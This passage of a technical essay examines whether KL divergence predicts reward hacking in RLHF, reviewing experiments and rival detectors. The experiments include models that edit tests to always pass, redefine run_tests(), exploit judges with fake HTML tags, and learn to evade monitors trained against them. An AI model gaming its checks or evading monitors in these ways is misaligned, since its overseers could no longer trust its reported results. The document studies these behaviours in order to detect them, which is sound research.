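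Gao and colleagues explain the shape with two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting for a higher proxy score then selects equally for gold score and noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. This kind of error never makes the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unfamiliar text. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think errors like these account for most of the β term, and β was smaller for larger proxies.

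For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. The table illustrates the effect with invented values, setting α to 1 for both proxies and β to 0.5 for the smaller one and 0.4 for the larger.

| KL (nats) | Gold score, smaller proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
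| 49 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 100 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

### Reading the results as Prentice tests

What follows is a reinterpretation of experiments by Gao and colleagues, which weren't designed to validate a surrogate endpoint. KL is the surrogate, the gold score is the true endpoint, and the treatment is whatever differs between two runs.

KL met all four conditions when Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. Runs with a larger coefficient levelled off at a lower KL, so the treatment changed the surrogate (condition 1). It also changed the gold score that a run settled at (condition 2), and the gold score varied with KL (condition 3). Runs with different coefficients followed the same curve of gold score against KL, so once KL was known, the coefficient made no further difference to the gold score (condition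 4).

Across runs with different KL penalties, KL tracked the gold score better than the number of training steps did. The penalty changes how fast KL rises, so after the same number of steps these runs had different KLs, and their gold scores followed the KL. Within a single run, the step count would track the gold score as well as KL does.

The evidence for condition 4 comes from only one set of runs, in which Gao and colleagues saw no measurable difference in gold score. They warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", such as the learning rate. It also depends on the choice of endpoint. At the same KL, penalised runs had a higher *proxy* score than unpenalised ones but no higher gold score. If the endpoint is the gap between the two scores, which Gao and colleagues use as a sign of how far a policy exploits its proxy, condition 4 fails even in these runs.

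KL is also hard to interpret even when it passes the four tests, because the gold score rises and then falls as KL increases. In the table's smaller-proxy column, going from 1 nat to 4 raises the gold score by 0.31, while going from 25 to 49 lowers it by 0.79. The relative effect, which Buyse and Molenberghs use to convert a change in the surrogate into a change in the outcome, therefore has no fixed sign. A penalty that cuts KL from 12.25 nats to 4 would leave the gold score at 1.31, which violates Prentice's original definition because the treatment changes the surrogate but not the outcome. An engineer who sees KL rise needs to know which side of the peak the run is on, and can't tell from KL alone.

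Suppose the treatment is the size of the proxy. In the invented table, the two runs with a KL of 25 nats have gold scores of 0.98 and 1.78. Gao and colleagues' real curves show the same pattern, with larger proxies getting better gold scores at the same KL, so condition 4 fails. With the proxy's size fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons also gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

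KL also fails as a proxy when comparing optimisation methods. Best-of-n reached both its gains and its losses in gold score at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning did. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is "an inadequate metric for quantity of (over)optimization" across methods. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

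Retraining the reward model partway through should break the link as well. Suppose a team splits a run into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and trains a new proxy on fresh data before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the gold scores from the rounds sum to

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With the smaller proxy from the table, one round of distance 5 gives 0.98, while two rounds of distance 2.5 give 2.71. This is a prediction under generous assumptions, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment. But teams do retrain their reward models, so a KL threshold from a one-round run may be much too strict for a run with several rounds.

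Policy size made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that a KL ceiling might carry over from a small policy to a larger one if the reward model stays the same.

A KL ceiling chosen for one reward model would not carry over to another. In the invented example, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats with the smaller proxy and at 20.1 nats with the larger one. Stopping the larger proxy's run at 7.4 nats gives a gold score of 1.63, slightly below its peak of 1.79. Stopping the smaller proxy's run at 20.1 nats gives 1.12 instead of 1.36, and no one could detect the mistake from the KL reading alone.

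The rise and fall doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods degrade at high KL in much the same way, often before one full pass through the data. They point out that reward hacking isn't well defined here, because there is no separate proxy reward to exploit. This complicates using KL as a sign of hacking, since quality can fall at high KL through over-fitting to preference data, without a hack in the usual sense.

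### Whether a KL penalty reduces hacking

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, in that it does not raise the gold-score curve but determines where on the curve the run ends. Their result is often quoted as showing that KL penalties don't work, but a penalty can greatly improve the final score. If a run with the smaller proxy would otherwise end at 49 nats, a penalty that holds it at 9 raises the final gold score from 0.19 to 1.35. But if the run would otherwise end at 9, a penalty that holds it at 1 lowers the score from 1.35 to 1.00.

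A more recent experiment found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They report similar reward hacking in all of the runs, with the gold judge's scores going down each time.

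They report that policies earned high scores from the training judge when the coefficient was *larger* than 0.01. This is probably a slip for "smaller", because a heavier penalty normally holds the proxy reward down. If so, the heavier penalties lowered the proxy reward and still did not protect the gold score, which would make the result stronger evidence against the penalty.

The penalty's failure to prevent hacking in the sweep doesn't show that KL is a poor indicator of hacking. Liu and colleagues' discussion of the sweep covers how the judges scored each run, but not how far each policy moved from the reference. KL may have risen sharply in every run as the hacking began, with the penalty too weak to stop it, in which case KL would have been an excellent warning sign. Or the policies may have found hacks close to the reference, in which case KL would have been useless for detecting them.

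The penalty may also have been weaker than its coefficient suggests, because GRPO, the training algorithm in these runs, divides rewards by their standard deviation, s, within each group of responses to the same prompt. Maximising r/s − beta · KL is the same as maximising r − (beta · s) · KL, so if s is about 0.1, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.01 on the original reward scale. Most policies in Liu and colleagues' unpenalised runs with judges of this kind ended near the maximum score of 9, where the spread is bound to be small, so a penalty would weaken just as the policy became good at getting high scores from the judge.

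Other experiments show a clear benefit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format. Some runs used an exact check to score correctness, and others used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the right answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems, in per cent, which doesn't depend on any judge. The last row is a different kind of penalty, which the next subsection explains.

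| | Exact check, 0.5B model | Exact check, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to exploit the judge with brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger model became even less accurate, falling from 37.5% to 1.9%. This is reward hacking even under the strict definition. With the KL penalty, the same setup reached 55.5% accuracy. With the exact check, where there was much less to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and did not help the larger one. The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, while the 1.5B results appear to come from single runs, but a difference of more than 50 points is unlikely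 to be due to chance.

Image generation gives similar evidence. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. One proxy reward was how accurately a program could read the words in the picture. The other was GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture has the right objects, colours and positions. Neither measures whether the picture looks good, and policies trained without a penalty drifted towards noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

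The table compares runs with penalty coefficients of 0 and 0.01. HPSv3 is a model that predicts which images people prefer, and diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

| | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text reward, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
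| GenEval reward, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval reward, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

In both tasks, the penalty brought predicted preference back above its starting value and restored almost all of the lost diversity. It also reduced the proxy score relative to the unpenalised run, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the penalty did anything more than stopping that run earlier would have done.

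The KL penalty reduced performance more when the task required the model to learn something new. He and colleagues trained a model to draw a specified number of objects, from one to nine. Its accuracy was 28% before training, 77% after training with no penalty, 56% with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and 41% with 0.04. The designers wanted the model to draw the right number of objects, so the penalty was mostly limiting legitimate learning here.

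None of these runs divided the reward by its standard deviation. He et al. found that dropping this step reduced hacking somewhat, even without a KL penalty. When all the images in a group score about the same, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies differences that are mostly noise.

Their own method applies the penalty only to suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the proxy reward than on two other reward models. The method also refreshes the reference policy from time to time and gives extra credit for diversity. On GenEval it reached a proxy score of 0.95, as high as with no penalty, with an HPSv3 score of 9.27 instead of 6.91. The information about which images to distrust came from disagreement between reward models, and KL was only the means of holding those images back. (Two of the quality scores that He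 and colleagues report, though not HPSv3, come from the same models that picked out the suspicious images, so those two are not independent checks.)

### Similar proxy reward, different true reward

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. In some runs, they penalised KL from the starting policy throughout. In others, they replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps, which they call a reference reset.

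In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/beta), up to a constant. After a reset, the next round multiplies by the same factor, so k rounds multiply by e^(kr/beta), which is the factor for a single round with a coefficient of beta/k. If training always reached the optimum, five rounds at 0.3 would end at the same policy as one long run at 0.06, with the same KL and the same true reward.

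Ackermann and colleagues ran this comparison with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. At the point where the theory predicts a match, the two runs had fairly similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score. When they plotted gold score against KL from the starting policy for a range of fixed coefficients, none did as well as the resets. Gradually lowering the coefficient during training helped, but less than the resets did. The next table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summary above a reference summary, with the KL coefficient tuned for the runs without resets.

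| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

When resets are the treatment, KL fails condition 4 because its relation to gold score depends on whether and how often the reference is reset. Longer gaps between resets gave a better gold score at the same KL. The proxy reward also fails, since two runs with similar reward curves differed in gold score. The KL on the dashboard is measured from the current reference and drops to zero at each reset, so engineers who want the distance from the starting model have to compute it separately.

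Ackermann and colleagues think the explanation lies in how sharply the proxy reward changes when the model's weights change. They argue that a slight change in the weights tends to lose most of the reward from a hack, but little of the reward from good behaviour. The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes with the weights. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses. The long stretches between resets seem to give the policy time to settle on weights where the reward is less sensitive to small changes.

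If so, it makes sense to penalise steepness directly. The gradient penalty subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective. To estimate its effect, the program computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. The penalty doesn't depend on the reference policy, so the model can move any distance from it.

In the maths experiments, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all four columns, by 12 points for the larger model with a judge. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the policies' win rates against reference answers were:

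| | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points. So in this setting the penalty seems to have improved the course of training as well as the stopping point, whereas Gao and colleagues claim that a KL penalty is equivalent to stopping early. The two results may differ because of the hyperparameters that Gao and colleagues warned about.

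The comparison may be somewhat unfair to KL because Ackermann and colleagues put the training library's standard KL estimate into the loss, which may have weakened the penalty, as Verma warns. They repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new starting policies and reward models. The gradient penalty did better in two of the three repetitions, and resets did better in the one with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

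The theory behind the gradient penalty has gaps too. It assumes that actions vary continuously and that similar responses have similar true rewards, but changing a single digit can make a maths answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy reward might be flat across a broad region of wrong answers. A gradient penalty could then push the policy towards a hack. The lookup table for the prime-number prompt might well be an example, since it would still pass the tests after small changes to its wording.

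### How far to trust a gold score

Every gold model is itself a proxy, so it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a 12-million-parameter proxy model picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picks "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picks a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picks a description of a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold score is 0.55, so by the experiment's definition of true reward this is a better answer than "A sponge".

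One riddle is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues note that single prompts are much noisier than averages. But they list the general problem as their main limitation. Their experiment measures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not the mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

This could bias the curves in either direction. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they probably share some of its mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, which looks like progress in the experiment. True quality might then peak at a lower KL than the gold score does. On the other hand, the gold model was trained on people's comparisons of fairly ordinary responses, so its scores are least reliable at high KL, where the policy's text is strange. Some of the measured fall in the gold score could be the gold model's error.

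Flaws in the stand-in matter more in some of the later experiments than in others. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, some policies learned to fool the gold judge itself. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences used to train the reward models and judged the final win rates, so a policy that exploited that model's biases would score well on both the reward model and the final evaluation. The maths results are much less exposed to this problem because they are scored on whether the final answer is right. The KL penalty also helped most in the maths experiments.

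Even a perfect gold model would not give the hack rate. A half-point drop in the average score could come from every response getting slightly worse, or from 5% of responses being hacks that each score 10 points lower.

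## Tests of KL and rival indicators against counted hacks

In some tasks, a program can determine whether each response is a hack. Researchers can then evaluate an indicator by counting the hacking runs it misses and the runs without hacking that it flags.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose an alarm flags 90% of runs that involve hacking and 20% of runs that don't. If 10 runs in 100 involve hacking, the alarm flags nine of them and 18 of the others, so a third of its alerts are correct. If 50 in 100 do, it flags 45 of them and 10 of the others, so 82% of its alerts are correct.

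To estimate these rates for KL, researchers need runs in which the policy hacks, runs in which it changes as much without hacking, and a KL value for each run. Recent experiments include many carefully labeled hacking runs, but hardly any report KL, so most of the direct evidence is about related quantities.

### Honest and hacking policies in Wordle

Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, asks whether an old policy's logs can show that a new policy is hacking. The policies are versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that play Wordle with a 156-word list. The player has six guesses at a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The true reward is higher for faster solutions. The proxy reward gives points for tiles, with more for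 yellow than for green, so a player can raise it by collecting yellow tiles instead of finishing the game.

A policy counts as hacking if it has a higher proxy score and a lower true score than the shared starting model. The label applies to whole policies, not single games.

Roussel first tried to train a reward-hacking policy by reinforcement learning, and failed seven times. In the sixth run, the policy started to drag games out to an average of six guesses, but by the end of training it was again solving them in under four. The seventh run removed the KL penalty. The proxy score still didn't rise (0.403, against 0.407 at the start), so the penalty can't have been the only thing preventing hacking.

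The hacking models in the final test therefore came from supervised training on games played by a script that collects yellow tiles. The subtlest one solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the starting model, so the solve rate alone would have suggested an improvement. But its average true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it was slower on many games.

Roussel initially labeled one policy a hacker because its true score fell by 0.051. Roussel then repeated the training twice and scored the resulting policies on the same secret words as the starting model. Their true scores changed by only −0.002 and +0.002, so Roussel withdrew the label.

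### What the Wordle logs could and could not separate

Roussel did not report KL. The main indicator was the effective sample size, or ESS, which measures how much the new policy's play overlaps with the logs. The logs hold 2,000 games by a policy trained with an honest reward, with 15% random exploration mixed in. Each game gets a weight w, which is the new policy's probability of making those guesses divided by the logging policy's. If the policies are identical, every weight is 1. If the new policy would hardly ever have played most of these games, a handful of them carry nearly all the weight. The usual formula, as a fraction of the n logged games, is

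ESS = (Σw)² / (n · Σw²).

With enough games, this approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the logging policy. KL can't exceed ln(1 + χ²), so an ESS of 0.64 means a KL of at most about 0.45 nats per game, and an ESS of 0.03 means at most 3.5. There is no matching lower limit, so an ESS near zero does not establish that KL is large. (Both figures compare the new policy with the logging policy, not with the model that training started from.)

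Roussel also recorded how often the new policy made "alien" guesses, which are words that the logging policy would pick only through random exploration, with a probability of about 0.001. If a policy is certain to choose such a word, that guess adds 6.9 nats to KL.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score | ESS | Alien guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reward, different settings | about the same | about the same | 0.64 | 5% |
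| Flawed reward, no lasting hack | about the same | about the same | 0.48 | 2% |
| Improved solver | higher | higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Degraded player | lower | lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Withdrawn hacker | higher | about the same | 0.00 | 12% |
| Subtle hacker | higher | lower | 0.00 | 15% |
| Mildly trained hacker | higher | lower | 0.00 | 16% |
| Severe hacker | higher | lower | 0.00 | 15% |

Roussel decided in advance to treat estimates from the logs as unreliable when ESS was below 0.05. ESS worked well for that purpose. For the three policies above the threshold, the estimates were within about 0.015 of the actual proxy score.

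Used as an alarm for hacking, the same threshold catches all three hackers, but it also flags the improved solver, the best player in the experiment, and the withdrawn hacker. Catching all three is weak evidence that the threshold rarely misses hackers. Even if the three were independent, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63%, and they all learned from versions of one scripted player and exploited the same proxy.

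Alien guesses look more promising, since the improved solver made hardly any. But that policy learned from the same kind of teacher as the starting model, so one would expect it to choose familiar words. Roussel describes the pattern as a candidate and notes that the experiment includes no hacker that sticks to familiar words, which this indicator would presumably miss. The withdrawn hacker is also a problem for the indicator, because 12% of its guesses were alien, as many as for the degraded player, even though its true score hadn't fallen. A cutoff between 12% and 15% would separate the hackers perfectly, but only because one can now choose it knowing which policies hacked.

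Any of these measures might only be detecting distance from the logs. Roussel therefore looked for an honest policy as far from the logs as the subtle hacker, adjusting how randomly one of the honest policies played until the variance of its weights was close to the hacker's. The matched policy played better than the logging policy, with a true score of 0.347 against 0.256. Roussel could not match the other two hackers, because the honest policy became bad at Wordle before it got far enough from the logs.

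Roussel split the logs into 20 parts and computed six diagnostics for both policies on each part. Three of them, including ESS, separated the two policies perfectly, but with one hacker and one control, this shows only that these two policies differ. To pass the test Roussel had fixed beforehand, a diagnostic had to follow the gap between estimated proxy and true score clearly more closely than it followed the variance of the weights. None of the six passed. ESS came nearest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 when the rule required 0.50.

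I don't think this experiment proves that no such diagnostic exists, because the hacker's gap was itself estimated from the weights that had just failed the reliability test, which made it a poor standard for comparison. But it is the only experiment here that compares a hacker with an honest policy at a similar distance, and it doesn't support the idea that distance measures can single out hacking.

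### KL around the start of hacking in image generation

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested KL directly, though probably not the KL of the policy. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, an image generator, on four reward models at once. Two of these (CLIP and ICT) score how well a picture matches its prompt, and the other two (HPS and HP) predict which pictures people prefer. Human experts judged that hacking began at step 200 and blamed HPS, which tends to push the generator towards over-saturated pictures with vertical stripes.

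Every 100 steps, Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for one prompt and recorded the mean, spread and KL for each reward model. They describe the entries as percentage changes in the caption, but the numbers look like raw values.

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS score | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| KL, HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
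| KL, CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| KL, ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| KL, HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

They describe the quantity only as KL "from a reference distribution". For a given prompt and step, a policy has a single KL from its starting point, but the table lists four, one per reward model. They probably compared the distributions of reward scores before and after training. If so, by the data-processing inequality, each figure is a lower bound on the KL between the two distributions of images, if the estimates are accurate. An estimate from 50 scores can be far off, because it depends heavily on how one treats scores that never occurred in the reference sample.

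All four values jump at step 200, which coincides with the experts' date. Engineers should look for this kind of spike, according to Verma's guide. The mean scores do not jump. On this prompt, the average HPS drifts down throughout. That is odd for a reward the generator is supposedly exploiting, and may mean that other prompts drove the hacking.

At step 300, Ba and colleagues still count the images as hacked, but three of the four KL values are lower than at step 100, before the hacking began. An alarm set at a KL of 10 would have gone off at step 200 but not at step 300, so it would catch the onset only if someone was watching at the time.

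The dip may not be real. A separate table in the paper covers step 300 for three prompts. The first prompt's mean scores are close to the step-300 means above, but its KL values (8.00, 13.18, 13.09 and 11.04) match the step-400 values to within 0.01. A column may be in the wrong place. In the same table, KL ranges from 4.9 to 19.5 at a single step, so a threshold that suits one prompt may be useless for another.

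Ba and colleagues acknowledge that KL could signal the collapse, but they object that all four values rise together, so KL can't identify the reward model responsible. This matters for their method, which removes faulty reward models during training, but much less for an alarm that only prompts an engineer to look at some pictures. The test doesn't show how often KL would raise false alarms, because the comparison includes no run without hacking in which KL could have spiked for some other reason.

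Their own alternative is a vision-language model that compares new pictures with examples of each reward model's typical hacks. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples, and each check cost 1.5 cents. That is impressive for the price, but the model needed examples of the failures beforehand, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

### Coding tasks with exact labels

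In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which hacks can be identified by arithmetic, without a judge. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A response is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

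In one puzzle, the goal was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A 3-billion-parameter model failed to solve it, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A 7-billion-parameter model replaced the checking function with one that always returns True.

Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They also fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hacked 85% of the time when sampled normally, and 96% when it always chose its most probable token. When they removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no hacking.

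They report no KL values, but the data-processing bound gives a rough idea of how large KL might have been. If the fine-tuned model hacked at the 1.2% rate of its training data, reaching 85% requires a KL of at least 3.3 nats per response. An engineer would have seen KL rise, but an increase in correct solutions from 1.2% to 85% would also have required at least 3.3 nats. KL from the fine-tuned model also excludes whatever changed during fine-tuning, the stage that introduced the hack.

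This environment has a much better indicator than KL. Every successful hack requires an edit to the test or the puzzle statement, so a program can detect hacks by comparing the returned files with the originals. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using such a check to penalise hacks during training. The check works because the designers know which lines a legitimate solution doesn't need to change. It would not detect the lookup table in the prime-number example, where the hack is inside the solution.

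The labels were less certain for the ordinary programming problems used to test whether the hacking carried over. A small GPT-5 model judged which solutions exploited the visible tests, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the apparent mistakes of an indicator scored against such labels would therefore be the labeller's.

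*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a different loophole. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own function with that name, the environment runs the model's version, which can accept any solution. The researchers still have the real tests, so they can identify every hack by running them.

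Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times on each set of problems, with a KL penalty throughout. Hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs on the hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, and in six of the ten on the easy set, where it initially solved 49%. The penalty therefore did not prevent hacking. The main results include no KL values, so they do not show whether KL would have given a useful warning. The easy set would be a very good test of this because all ten runs had the same starting model, penalty and number of steps. Plotting their KL curves would show whether, and when, the six runs in which hacks outnumbered correct solutions separate from the other four.

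### Predicting the start of hacking

The largest collection of labelled runs comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's *SimHack* (2026). They trained two Qwen3 models 325 times on programming problems, under 33 recipes that varied settings such as the order of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the learning rate and the KL coefficient. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks.

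The starting hack rate did not determine onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach a 50% hack rate than policies that had hardly hacked at all. The data-processing bound sets a higher minimum KL divergence for a hack that starts out rarer, but it doesn't determine how long a policy takes to reach that divergence, so the rarer hack can still reach 50% sooner.

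Deng and colleagues report neither KL values nor how the onset of hacking changed with the KL coefficient, which was 0.001 in most runs and 0.01 in others. They plan to release responses, labels and rewards, but computing KL would also require the saved models. With KL values, the 325 runs would be enough to estimate both misses and false alarms.

Deng and colleagues' counts also depend on how they define a hack. Most of the runs use the run_tests() loophole. In these, they count a response as a hack if its test function is rigged, even when the code itself is correct, while Wong and colleagues put such responses in a separate category. In a smaller set of runs, the prompt shows a few example tests, and passing them is enough for full reward. A response there counts as a hack only if it passes all the visible examples and *none* of the hidden tests. A lookup table that returns 0 for every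 other input would not be counted if 0 were the right answer to even one hidden test. This rule probably produces few false positives but misses some hacks.

An alternative to KL is a small simulator fitted to labelled runs. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws some responses and adjusts the probabilities on every prompt, using effects learned from real runs. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to predict when hacking would begin under eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

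The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes was 0.85. One of the eight recipes had an error of zero, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and were assigned the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%, which is still good compared with using real runs as the predictor. The median of five real runs missed the median of five others by 23.5% across the eight recipes. Groups of runs with the same recipe can therefore differ a lot, and comparing KL and onset between just two runs would be nearly meaningless.

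Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The simulator learned from labelled hacks on the same prompts, so it did not have to infer hacking from distance or reward. However, it predicts only the kinds of hack that someone has already labelled.

### Outliers in the reward model and short reasoning

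No program can label the hacks in open-ended chat. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for them in the reward model's internal representation of each response. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses a response into a vector h. Training favours keeping information in h that predicts which response people prefer and penalises keeping anything else. The paper adds a statistical test for outliers to an earlier conference version of InfoRM.

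They first collect the vectors of responses from the supervised model, before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new response is then

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures distance along each direction in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose h has two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A response 4 units from the mean along the first has a D² of 16, while one 4 units away along the second has a D² of only 1.8. If the vectors follow a bell curve, D² exceeds 9.2 just 1% of the time in two dimensions, so the test would flag the first response and pass the second. The share of responses the test flags is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. It should start at about 1% and rise as hacking spreads.

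Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the original cluster. GPT-4 judged which responses were hacks, so the labels are less reliable than those obtained by running code.

Like KL, D² measures departure from the policy before training, but it should be unaffected by changes unrelated to preference, which ought to mean fewer false alarms. But the vectors come from the same reward model that the policy is learning to exploit, so a hack that InfoRM encodes like an ordinary good answer would not be an outlier. Neither would a hack that the supervised model already produced often. For example, if a tenth of the original answers flattered the user, flattery would be part of the cluster.

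Miao and colleagues also penalise D² during training, arguing that token-level KL penalties restrict the policy more than necessary. This trains the policy against the indicator. Wong and colleagues found that policies trained against a monitor often learned to evade it, even when the monitor was accurate before training. A team that wants to use MOP as an alarm would do better to keep it out of the training objective.

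Another rival indicator uses the model's written reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues point to TRACE, a detector that cuts the reasoning short at successive points to measure how much of it the model needs to earn its reward. A model that has found a shortcut should need very little. But an honest model can also solve an easy problem with little reasoning, so the detector has to account for each problem's difficulty to avoid false alarms.

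### Misses and false alarms compared

The Wordle rows count the five policies that did not meet the definition of a hacker as benign, including the degraded player.

| Indicator | Hacks missed | Benign changes flagged | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of the policy | No figures from Roussel, Khalifa and colleagues or Deng and colleagues | No figures | None from these experiments |
| ESS below 0.05 | 0 of 3 hackers | 2 of 5 policies, including the best player | Weak: one seed, one game, one flawed proxy |
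| More than 5% alien guesses | 0 of 3 hackers | 2 of 5 policies | Weak: cutoff chosen after the results |
| KL, apparently of reward scores | Rose at onset, low again at step 300 | Not tested | Very weak: one prompt and a possible table error |
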